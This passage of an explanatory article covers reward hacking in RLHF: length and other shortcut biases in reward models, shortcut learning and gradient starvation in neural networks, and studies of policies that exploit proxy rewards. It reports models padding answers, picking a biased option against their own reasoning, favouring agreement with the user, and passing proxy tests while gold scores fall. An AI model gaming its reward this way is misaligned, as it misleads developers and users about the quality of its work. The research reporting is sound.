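# Early-learned proxy features and the exploitation of proxy rewards in reinforcement learning from feedback

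## What does it mean to exploit a proxy reward early in training?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. Because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, developers collect comparisons between answers, train a second network to predict which answer people would prefer, and then train the language model to write answers that this network scores highly. The score is a proxy reward, a number that stands in for what people want. A model can often raise its score without writing better answers, which researchers call reward hacking.

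Length is the standard example of a proxy reward. Suppose human raters prefer thorough answers, and thorough answers tend to be long. A reward model trained on their choices may reward length itself, and the language model may then learn to pad its answers. Padding is much easier than being thorough, so there is a fair chance the model learns to pad first.

### From comparisons to a score

The usual pipeline has three stages (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers first take a model trained on a large body of writing to predict text, and fine-tune it on good example answers. The fine-tuned model then writes several responses to each of many prompts, and annotators say which they prefer. In OpenAI's version, annotators typically ranked four to nine responses per prompt (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*).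 Each ranking yielded every possible pair, so four responses gave six comparisons and nine gave thirty-six.

Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public collection of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer, which was correct but also much more cautious and longer, at 33 words against two. This pair alone doesn't show which of these properties led to the preference. Finding out would require many pairs in which the same answer isn't always the correct, longer and more cautious one.

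To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that gives a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. They fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and turns two scores into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Fitting adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between two scores matters, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes no prediction.

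Now suppose the longer response won 60% of the comparisons and the network could detect only which response was longer. The best fit would give the longer response a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, which would accurately summarize the data. Length has some predictivity, meaning that on its own it predicts the correct label better than chance. But it is a shortcut feature, because it correlates with high reward in the training data and is not what the developers wanted to measure.

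Real reward models do have this problem, though not always in the expected direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school maths. They lengthened correct answers from an average of 171 words to 477 without changing the result, and paired each with an incorrect answer of ordinary length. An older model did no better than chance when the correct answers were their normal length, but chose the padded ones at a high rate. Several newer, stronger models penalised padded answers instead. Their developers had curated the training data to counter a preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

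### AI judges and automatic tests

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers often use substitutes. One is an AI judge, a language model that scores or compares responses. AI judges are cheap but have their own biases. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 serves as its own judge and marks responses against written rubrics, and that Kimi K3 was trained using a judge that writes a rubric and runs a tournament between candidates.

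The other substitute is an automatic test, which compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known one, or runs a program against a set of checks, and typically returns 1 or 0. The test doesn't directly reward length, but it covers very little of what people care about. A correct final number gets full marks whether the working was sound or invented. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats this weakness as a gap between proxy and goal like any other.

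To find out whether a model is exploiting its proxy reward, researchers need a second measure that they keep out of training, called the gold reward. It can come from human judgments or hidden tests, but many experiments use a stronger model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as gold for its smaller language models and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones. The gold model labeled comparisons, the researchers trained a proxy on those labels, and they then tracked both scores as the language models trained. This setup makes gold scores available at every step, but it measures only the gap between the two scores. Researchers still have to infer how far either score is from what people want.

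### How the policy learns from the score

Reinforcement learning has its own word for the model in training. It is the policy, seen as a probability distribution over the responses to a prompt. At each step the policy writes several responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm compares each score with the average. The difference is the response's advantage. A response with a positive advantage becomes more probable, one with a negative advantage less. In symbols, the algorithm moves the policy's parameters in the direction of

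E[ A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

In the policy gradient, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y to prompt x, A(x, y) is the advantage, ∇ log π(y | x) is the parameter change that would make the response more probable, and E is an average over sampled prompts and responses.

If four responses score 2.0, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.6, their average is 1.2 and their advantages are +0.8, 0, −0.2 and −0.6. If the first response leads only because it is the longest, the update raises the probability of the whole response, including its padding, and the next batch will tend to contain slightly longer responses. This is why Ono and colleagues emphasize the sign of the advantage. If the proxy scores a bad response above the average, the update makes that response more likely when it should make it less likely.

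It follows that a policy cannot learn an exploit that never appears in its sampled responses. It also cannot learn from a property that all the sampled responses share. If the four responses had been equally long, length would not have affected their advantages. Agnihotri and Kapoor likewise observe that a group of responses that all fail automatic tests produces no update. Neither obstacle applies to length, because sampled responses vary in length from the first step.

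Most of the literature uses one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which most of the early large RLHF systems used, estimates the average score with a separate value network and clips updates that would change a token's probability too much in one round. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the clipping but drops the value network and instead averages the scores of a group of sampled responses, as in the example above.

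### Measuring how far the policy has moved

RLHF normally deducts something from the reward as the policy drifts away from a fixed reference model, which is usually the starting model. The deduction is the KL penalty, and it is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

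A simple example is a prompt with only two possible responses, one short and one long. The reference model writes each half the time. After some training, the policy writes the long one 90% of the time. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), which is 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37. It would be zero if the policy still matched the reference model. Swapping the two models in the formula gives 0.51 instead.

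With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the penalty for this shift is about 0.037 points. If a long response scores 0.41 points more than a short one, the shift raises the average reward by 0.4 × 0.41, or about 0.16 points. This is more than four times the penalty, so the policy gains from the shift. The divergence would be the same if the long response were much better than the short one, because it measures only how large the change is.

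### Why a good fit can still mislead

Agnihotri and Kapoor ask that a reward be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the responses it scores 0.8 should be correct, and that this should remain true as the policy changes. For a Bradley-Terry reward model, calibration means that people prefer the higher-scoring response in 73% of the pairs whose scores differ by one point. Calibration is different from accuracy, because a reward model can pick the preferred response in every pair and still be badly overconfident or underconfident. Since the policy gradient depends on the size of score differences as well as their order, an exaggerated difference influences the update more than it should.

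It is hard to keep a reward model calibrated during training because it learned from responses that the starting model wrote. Suppose those responses ran from 50 to 300 words, and the longer ones were slightly better. The reward model will then do well on new pairs of similar responses. During training, however, the responses grow to 600 words and then to 1,000, lengths that no annotator has compared. The reward model may extend the trend it learned and keep giving longer responses higher scores, even when people would not approve of them more.

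Liu and colleagues state that a reward model's mistakes may be small on average over the comparisons it learned from, but optimisation favours the outputs with the highest scores, and some of those scores are high because of a mistake. Lambert, in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training data but not elsewhere. In overoptimisation, the gold reward rises with the proxy reward at first, then falls as the proxy reward keeps rising.

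Experiments show both the drift and the loss of accuracy. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), average response length grew from 574 tokens (word pieces) to 1,480 when the researchers froze the reward, but only from 553 to 648 in a matched run with online training. Ono and colleagues measured their proxy's accuracy on the policy's current responses. Under a standard variant of GRPO, accuracy fell towards 50%, the level expected by chance, as the KL divergence grew.

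Agnihotri and Kapoor's own judge had about half the calibration error of an ordinary judge built on the same network. But on problems that the starting model mostly failed, it gave responses an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, when only 17% were. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the judge, so this unfavorable result is more persuasive than their headline result.

A reward model's scores on a fixed benchmark therefore predict rather little about how it will behave in training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) make this their central argument in *Reward Bias Substitution*, noting that developers check a reward on one set of responses and the policy then optimises it on another.

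### A wrong reward and a wrong lesson

In the length example, the reward itself is at fault, and anyone who read enough of the scored responses would find padded ones that scored too high. But a policy can also learn the wrong goal when every reward is correct, which is called goal misgeneralisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Because the coin had never moved during training, going to that spot had always earned the same reward as getting the coin.

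In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained language models on multiple-choice maths questions where the correct option was always A, then tested them with the options shuffled. Llama 3.1 8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% of the questions right. Without the biased training, it chose A 26% of the time and got 82% right. Some models worked out the correct number in their written reasoning and still picked A, so they had not forgotten how to do the maths. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly did not learn to favour A under the same reward.

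The two problems need different remedies. Correcting the reward model helps against padding, but it would not have helped in the coin example, where the reward had no error to correct and the training levels needed more variety.

In RLHF, one of the two failures can also lead to the other. A reward model that favours longer answers for their length has generalised wrongly from labels that may all have been correct, and the policy is then trained on the wrong reward. This may be why Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking lists goal misgeneralisation among the term's near-synonyms.

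### What "early" can refer to

A reward model learns some features before others while developers are fitting it to comparisons, before reinforcement learning of the policy begins. For example, it might predict preferences mostly from length after a few hundred pairs and pick up factual accuracy much later. The order depends on both a feature's predictivity and its availability, or how easily a network extracts and uses it.

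Once reinforcement learning begins, the policy also finds some exploits before others, and this order need not match the order in which the reward model learned the flaws behind them. A reward model could learn to overrate a rare phrase almost immediately, while the policy might take a thousand steps to produce that phrase. The timing of an exploit at this stage depends on its discoverability, which is how soon the policy samples the rewarded shortcut often enough to reinforce it.

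Researchers date an exploit by its onset, but they define onset differently. *SimHack* (2026), which studies how to forecast reward hacking, defines it as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses hack. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires both a gap between the proxy and a clean score and visible shortcut behaviour, and reports onsets that vary substantially between kinds of bias.

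The first exploit may come late in training. In a run described in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), the policy wrote honest solutions at the start. Its pass rate on the gold measure peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while its pass rate on the proxy rose to 86%. A low initial rate of hacking also offers little reassurance, since *SimHack* allows for a policy that seldom hacks at first, then discovers an exploit and quickly amplifies it.

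"Early" can also describe a goal or habit that forms in the first part of training and outlasts the conditions that produced it. A policy that learned to pad its answers under a faulty reward model might keep padding them after developers fixed the reward. In a similar experiment, Mishra and colleagues trained their biased models for 200 more steps with the correct answers shuffled, and many largely recovered on the maths questions. However, two of the Qwen2.5 1.5B runs still chose A about 84% of the time on general-knowledge questions from outside the training task, though that test had only fifty questions.

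## Why do neural networks learn some features before others?

Reward models and image classifiers both learn from labelled examples by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters in the direction that most reduces its error. Researchers have studied the order in which networks learn features mainly in image classifiers and small artificial problems, where they know which features the data contain. Early in training, a network can rely more on a highly available feature, meaning one that is easy for it to use, than on a more predictive feature in the same data.

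### A worked example with two features

Suppose every example has a label y of +1 or −1, and a model sees only two numbers. The core feature always equals the label. The shortcut is +3 or −3, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. The model multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results:

f = w_core · x_core + w_short · x_short

Both weights start at zero. Training reduces half the squared error, ½(f − y)², by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with steps so small that the weights change continuously. Time is then the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Averaged over the data, the weights change at these rates:

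dw_core/dt = 1 − w_core − 2.4 · w_short

dw_short/dt = 2.4 − 2.4 · w_core − 9 · w_short

The 2.4 is the average product of the shortcut and the label, 3 × (0.9 − 0.1), and the 9 is the shortcut squared. At the start, the core's weight grows at a rate of 1 and the shortcut's at 2.4. The model multiplies the shortcut's weight by 3, so the shortcut's contribution to the output grows at 7.2. The shortcut's larger scale increases both its gradient and its effect on the output, which more than makes up for the 10% of cases where it is wrong.

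Solving the equations gives the size of each contribution at time t:

core: 1 − 0.929 · e^(−0.335t) − 0.071 · e^(−9.66t)

shortcut: 0.772 · (e^(−0.335t) − e^(−9.66t))

The last two columns of the table show the model's output for an example whose label is +1.

| Time | Shortcut's contribution | Core's contribution | Output if the features agree | Output if they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.86 | −0.43 |
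| 1.6 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

At time 0.5 the model gets every conflicting example wrong and every other example right, so its accuracy is 90%. Accuracy stays at 90% from the start of training until about time 1.58, when the core feature's contribution overtakes the shortcut's, and then jumps to 100%. A developer who stopped at time 0.5, perhaps because accuracy had levelled off, would keep a model that follows the shortcut whenever the two features disagree. They would see little sign of the problem in the squared error, which would already have fallen by 78%. On new data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, this model would score 10%, while the model at time 10 would score 100%.

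If both features had a scale of 1, the core feature would lead throughout, with 0.34 to the shortcut's 0.25 at time 0.5. Each feature's predictivity is the same in both versions, so the shortcut's early lead comes entirely from its availability.

More training solves the problem here, but the example is unusually easy. The core feature predicts the label perfectly, the data contain no noise, and the model is linear, meaning it can only weight its inputs and add them up.

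### Separating predictivity from availability

Predictivity and availability are hard to tell apart in most real data, so Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built artificial datasets that let them set each one separately. For every example, they drew two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. Each number came from a bell curve centred above zero for one class and below zero for the other. Moving a feature's centres further from zero made its sign match the label more often, which raised its predictivity.

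They then turned each hidden number into a list of 100 numbers and added the two lists together to make the network's input. This let them change a feature's availability in two ways. They could amplify a feature by multiplying its list by a larger factor, which makes it stand out more without making it more predictive. They could also nest a feature by passing its list through the layers of a random network. Nesting preserves the information, but the trained network has to undo those layers to use it.

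Using the shortcut isn't necessarily a mistake. In these experiments the core feature was right only 90% of the time, so even the best possible classifier relied partly on the shortcut. When the shortcut is right 85% of the time and the features have the correlation that Hermann and colleagues used, the best classifier weights the core feature about two and a half times as heavily as the shortcut.

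Hermann and colleagues measured departures from this optimum. They tested each trained network on a grid of 900 points covering all combinations of the two features, and compared its decisions with those of a rule that used only the shortcut and a rule that used only the core. The difference gave a reliance score from −1 (core only) to +1 (shortcut only). They computed the same score for the statistically optimal classifier and subtracted it:

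shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

When the two features were equally predictive, an eight-layer network relied more on whichever was more available. When the less predictive feature, the shortcut, was available enough, the network relied more on it anyway, and one such network had a shortcut bias of 0.53. Deeper networks had more shortcut bias on the same data.

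Linear networks had relatively little bias, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. This was true both for ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero, and for tanh units, which squash values into a fixed range. The result for linear networks is consistent with the worked example, where a linear model learned the shortcut first but dropped it by the end of training, because Hermann and colleagues measured networks after training. Availability mainly affects when a linear network learns a feature, but in a nonlinear network it also affects which features the network ends up using.

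Hermann and colleagues supported this with a mathematical analysis of very wide two-layer networks. They calculated how much a network's predictions would change if someone slightly rescaled one of the features. A linear network was equally sensitive to both features, whatever their scales. A ReLU network was more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a × μ, where a is the feature's scale and μ is the distance of its class centres from zero, which rises with predictivity. Availability therefore outweighs predictivity when

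a_short / a_core > μ_core / μ_short

If a core feature is correct 90% of the time and a shortcut 85% of the time, the ratio on the right is about 1.24, so the shortcut would be learned first if its scale were 24% larger. A shortcut that is correct only 60% of the time would need about five times the core feature's scale.

These thresholds show which feature the network favours, but not by how much. The derivation assumes that the examples in each class lie close together, and it approximates the ReLU network with a simpler function. The difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative, so it could be tiny near the threshold. The experiments on depth used a shortcut feature with 64 times the scale of the core feature.

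Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern in images. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, to predict a label from pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the classifier relied too much on the circle's colour, even when the square's colour was the better predictor.

They also used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Classifiers trained to recognise the type of bird relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. The classifiers did better on birds with the wrong background if the birds in the training pictures were larger, or if the researchers had removed parts of the background or its colour. This is good evidence that availability has its own effect, because the researchers changed the background's prominence but not its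 predictivity.

### Shortcuts as the fastest patterns to learn

Hermann and colleagues based their theory on the neural tangent kernel, which describes how training on one example affects the network's output on another. For any two examples the kernel is a single number. It is large if a small training step on one would change the output on the other a lot, and zero if the step would make no difference. Formally,

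K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where ∇f(x) lists how much the output for x changes with each parameter, and the dot multiplies two such lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If a network responds mainly to backgrounds, two different birds over water will have a large kernel value.

In a very wide network the kernel hardly changes during training, which makes the course of learning easy to calculate. The kernel splits into eigenfunctions, which are patterns of outputs across the examples that the network learns independently of one another. Each has an eigenvalue λ that sets its speed. Under squared error and with a learning rate η, the share of a pattern that the network has not yet learned at time t is

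e^(−ηλt)

The worked example has two such patterns, with eigenvalues of about 9.66 and 0.335 (η is 1). The fast pattern consists mostly of the shortcut. The slow pattern is concentrated on the examples where the features conflict. By time 0.5 the model has learned 99% of the fast pattern but only 15% of the slow one. The model therefore fits the conflicting examples last, although they are the only ones that show which feature is reliable.

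Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, generalised this to data that fall into clusters, such as waterbirds over water and waterbirds over land. They assumed a linear network and a dataset in which most examples belong to clusters that share the shortcut. They proved that patterns aligned with the larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner. In their account, a shortcut can be easy to learn because it is common or because it is prominent.

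They also found that large clusters keep more influence after training has finished, provided that examples within a cluster vary. In their formula, when the cluster centres are at right angles to one another and one unit from zero, and all clusters have the same internal variance σ², a cluster containing a share π of the data has an influence of

π / (σ² + π)

With a variance of 1, a cluster holding 45% of the data has an influence of 0.31 and one holding 5% has an influence of 0.05, a ratio of more than six to one. With a variance of 0.01, the influences are 0.98 and 0.83, a ratio of about 1.2. So a shortcut can remain after training on noisy data even though it disappears in the noise-free worked example. However, Lim and colleagues derived these influences from the linear function with the lowest squared error, which is the best a linear network can do on the training data. The unequal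 influence is therefore not the kind of departure from the optimum that Hermann and colleagues measured.

To test the theory on nonlinear networks, Lim and colleagues first mapped which parts of an image each eigenfunction depended on in a small image classifier. The eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues depended mainly on the background in Waterbirds images, and on the patch in images of handwritten digits with a small patch in the corner.

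They also measured availability in real datasets by how closely a labelling of the examples lines up with the kernel's top eigenfunctions. Labels based on the shortcut generally scored higher than the true labels. The gap was clear for coloured digits, at 0.098 with a spread of 0.013 over five runs. For Waterbirds, it was only 0.015, with a spread of 0.045, when the network trained on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. It was more consistent under squared error, at 0.018 with a spread of 0.008. The researchers had chosen the shortcut labels for the photographs from a trained network's predictions, so it is unsurprising that the network's predictions matched those labels slightly better than the true ones.

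The most useful result for reward models may be that pretraining can reduce a network's use of a shortcut. Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to tell cats from dogs in pictures where the animal's colour was a shortcut. A network that started from random weights relied on colour. One pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that includes cats and dogs, relied more on the animals themselves, and the true labels were more available to it. Availability therefore depends on the network as well as the data. Developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models, so pretraining probably determines much of what reward models can learn easily, including some features that people do want to reward.

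Lim and colleagues note that their proofs cover only linear networks and an idealised distribution of clusters, and that the result about speed also assumes infinite width. They also note that increasing a feature's scale raises its eigenvalue but can reduce its influence after training, so eigenvalues do not always predict that influence.

Their availability score also missed one of the shortcuts when the data contained two. In a version of Waterbirds with smaller birds, the network first learned to call everything a landbird, because most of the pictures showed landbirds. The background had a lower availability score than the true labels, and the network learned it more slowly at first, but the background predicted the network's later answers better than the true labels did.

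### How one feature starves another

Learning a feature early matters partly because the network often learns other features more slowly afterward. This slowdown, called gradient starvation, happens because errors drive training and the first feature removes most of them.

In the worked example, the core's contribution would reach 0.39 at time 0.5 and 0.95 at time 3 without the shortcut, but it reaches only 0.21 and 0.66 with the shortcut present. The core is equally predictive in both cases, but the shortcut has already removed most of the error that the core would have learned from.

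Cross-entropy can make starvation last much longer. Under this loss, the strength of an example's gradient is one minus the probability the network gives the correct label. With two classes, it is 0.5 when the network is undecided, 0.12 when the correct label's logit leads by 2, and 0.02 when it leads by 4. An example that the network classifies correctly and confidently therefore contributes almost nothing to further learning, whichever feature produced the confidence.

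The Bradley-Terry loss for reward models has the same form, applied to the difference between two scores. If an easy feature such as length already gives the preferred response a much higher score, the reward model will learn little about accuracy from that pair.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki et al., 2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" and studied how a feature's frequency affects how quickly a network learns it. In its setup, every example in a class has one feature, and some also have a second. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one identifies the class with certainty. The paper proves, for a simple network and under strong assumptions, that the network learns the rarer feature more slowly. If that feature appears in 10% of the class, then by the time the network is 99.99% confident about examples with only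 the common feature, it is at most 72% confident about an example with only the rare one.

They also brightened all the dogs and darkened all the cats in a set of photographs, then trained a standard network to tell them apart. It scored 100% on new pictures altered in the same way and 43.2% on unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. The training pictures still showed whiskers, ears and other features that distinguish cats from dogs, but once the network could classify the pictures by brightness, it had no errors left from which to learn those features.

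*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives the idea a formal definition. Let s_i be the strength of feature i in the kernel, and let z_j be the trained network's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

dz_j / d(s_i²) < 0

which means that making feature i stronger leaves the trained network responding less to feature j. The main theorem covers a very wide network with two classes and two features whose learning is coupled. Under cross-entropy, the stronger feature always starves the weaker one. As Hermann and colleagues point out, this notion of strength combines predictivity and availability, so the theorem does not show which of the two is responsible.

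The same work includes a simple demonstration with two curved groups of points on a plane. When a straight line could not separate the groups, a small network used both the horizontal and the vertical position. After a slight shift made it just possible to separate them with a straight line, the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training and several standard methods for preventing overfitting did not change this.

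If excessive confidence causes starvation, limiting confidence should help. The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises the square of the network's outputs so that no feature can keep pushing them higher. One experiment used coloured digits whose colour matched the label 80% to 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test. Ordinary training gave 23.7% test accuracy and spectral decoupling gave 68.4%. A network given the digits in grey reached 73.0%.

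The penalised network had still learned the colours. On coloured pictures with the digits removed, it scored the same 9.4% as the ordinary network, because both followed the misleading colour. But the penalised network was less confident about colour and had also learned the shapes, which could outweigh the colour when both were present. In this experiment, the ordinary network failed mainly because it had not learned the shapes, and knowing the colours did relatively little harm by itself.

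The remedy may work less well elsewhere, because the researchers tuned it with access to the test conditions, which a developer facing an unknown shortcut would not have. In a second experiment, on hair colour in photographs of celebrities, it raised accuracy on blond men from 40% to 83%, but that version had four settings to tune.

Lim and colleagues also argue that overconfidence cannot fully explain why networks rely on shortcuts. They proved that, for a linear network, a very strong penalty on outputs leads to the same decision boundary as squared error. They also showed that a common shortcut can still tilt that boundary. In their experiments on Waterbirds and celebrity photographs, networks relied on shortcuts whether they were trained with cross-entropy, squared error or spectral decoupling.

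Gradient starvation can also be useful when the first feature a network learns is the right one, because it discourages the network from fitting accidental details of the training examples. Tachet des Combes and colleagues suggested that this might help explain why large networks generalise as well as they do. Starvation becomes a problem when the easy feature stops predicting the label, which can't be foreseen from the training error.

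### Batch size and noise

The accounts so far mostly concern the data and the network, but Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, predict that the training procedure also affects which feature a network learns. They treat each training example as a player with two strategies, pushing the parameters towards the core feature or towards the shortcut. An example's payoff is the drop in its own loss, and strategies with higher payoffs become more common. Under their assumptions, gradient descent on the whole dataset at once ends with every example pushing towards the shortcut, while training on small random batches ends with every example pushing towards the core feature.

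The difference arises because, when all the examples are pooled, most push the network towards the shortcut and counteract those that push it towards the core feature. A random batch sometimes contains several examples that push towards the core feature, and their updates reinforce one another.

In an experiment on coloured digits, the network learned colour first and the digits later. When each training step used the whole dataset, the examples' gradients still separated mainly by colour at the end of training, whereas with batches of 128 they separated mainly by digit. Test accuracy differed much less, at 97.10% for the whole dataset and 98.06% for the small batches, but the test images had the same link between colour and label as the training images. Reversing that link in the test images would have been a stronger check on whether the network had stopped using colour.

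Li and colleagues also found that adding random noise to the pictures strengthened the shortcut. This is consistent with Lim and colleagues' finding that variation within clusters increases the influence of the common feature, though the two groups arrived at their results in different ways. If noisy labels have the same effect as noisy inputs, which neither group tested, training a reward model on inconsistent human judgements would also strengthen its shortcuts.

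The game-theoretic model depends on the strong assumption that separate parts of the network handle the core feature and the shortcut. Li and colleagues offer some support for it. When they retrained the last layer of one network to recognise either digits or colours using as few neurons as possible, it used three of the 32 available neurons for digits and a different neuron for colour. Their analysis covers only supervised learning, so it does not extend directly to policies trained by reinforcement learning, or to maze agents that come to prefer a shape or a colour.

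## Which shortcuts do reward models learn from preference data?

Length is the best-documented shortcut in reward models. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the improvement in reward during RLHF came from longer responses, and traced most of the problem to the reward models. Researchers had long noticed that responses grow during RLHF, but most had treated the growth as a side effect of PPO.

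### How much of the reward gain came from length

Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model and then a policy for each of three public datasets, starting from versions of Llama-7B. WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as the preferred one. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of conversational replies, all written by a language model that was instructed to be unhelpful in the rejected ones.

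"A Long Way to Go" separated the effect of length from other improvements by sorting responses into bins 20 tokens wide and comparing the average reward in each bin before and after PPO. A policy that had learned only to write more would move its responses into higher-scoring bins without raising the average in any of them. This is nearly what happened on WebGPT, where the average reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 within bins.

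| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remained at fixed length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% figure for WebGPT is uncertain because few responses had similar lengths before and after PPO. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer, the share was 15%. The figure for Stack may be high partly because the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy could not gain much by writing more.

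The last row of the table comes from an experiment in which Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

R(y) = 1 − | length(y) / L − 1 |

L is a target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. A 78-token response scores 0.5 and a 156-token response scores 1, regardless of content. Policies trained on this formula beat the starting model about as often as policies trained on the learned rewards did.

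The judges in these comparisons were language models simulating human annotators, and they may have favoured length themselves, but that can't be the whole explanation. When Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight responses from the starting WebGPT model, the picks averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. The policy trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. The experiment shows that, by this measure, the learned reward models contributed little that a target length could not, but it doesn't show that RLHF only made responses longer.

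The preference labels favoured longer responses only slightly. The longer response won 55.7% of comparisons in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. The reward models' scores tracked length much more closely. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. The WebGPT reward model picked the preferred response 61.5% of the time, only about six percentage points better than a rule that always picks the longer one.

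Singhal and colleagues tried to correct this by removing pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often. The results differed between datasets:

- On WebGPT, the correlation with length disappeared, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, which is barely better than chance.
- On Stack, the correlation also disappeared, and accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%. The resulting policy nevertheless wrote shorter answers than the starting model and beat the ordinary PPO policy 57% of the time.
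- On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. The reward model may have been using some other feature that goes with length.

In a reward model trained on harmlessness, reward had a correlation of about −0.3 with response length, perhaps because a short refusal is often the most harmless reply. Whether a reward model favors long or short answers evidently depends on its training data.

### What later work changed

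*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) also reported a strong correlation between response length and reward in a model trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data. In the training data for *RRM* (2024), about 60% of the preferred responses were longer than the rejected ones.

The main change since then is that developers now correct for length, sometimes too much. Yet on RewardBench2, a benchmark with varied prompts, Fein and colleagues still found a rank correlation of 0.27 between length and reward for one of the overcorrected models, compared with 0.61 for an older model. A positive correlation isn't necessarily a fault, because longer answers to some prompts are better.

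Length is also no longer the most worrying shortcut. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models for several others:

- **Confidence.** All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with an expression of doubt. Adding doubt to correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%.
- **Agreement with the user.** On questions that a reward model could otherwise answer correctly, it sided with a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time.
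- **Position.** Accuracy on multiple-choice questions varied by 2% to 28% depending on where the correct option appeared.
- **Writing style.** Rewards correlated weakly with how typical a response was of particular language models.

They then tried to remove some of these biases from the trained models. For length, they averaged the difference between a reward model's internal activations on long and short versions of the same answers, and subtracted that component before the model computed its score. This reduced the biases for length, expressions of doubt and, in most models, position. It did not work well for agreement, because the reward models then favored agreement less whether the user was right or wrong.

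Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, and argue that it can occur when a reward model relies on several correlated shortcuts, each of which partly predicts quality. If longer answers also tend to have more headings and sound more confident, a policy that can no longer increase its reward through length may still do so by adding headings and sounding confident.

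### Intended and unintended features

Most of these tests examine one shortcut at a time. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, instead estimated the effects of 19 features together, using 160,800 pairs of conversations that Anthropic had collected to teach helpfulness and harmlessness. These two were the target features. The other 17 were "spoiler" features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which a reward model might learn by accident. GPT-4 Turbo marked which features each conversation had, and Revel and colleagues fitted the rewards with a regression:

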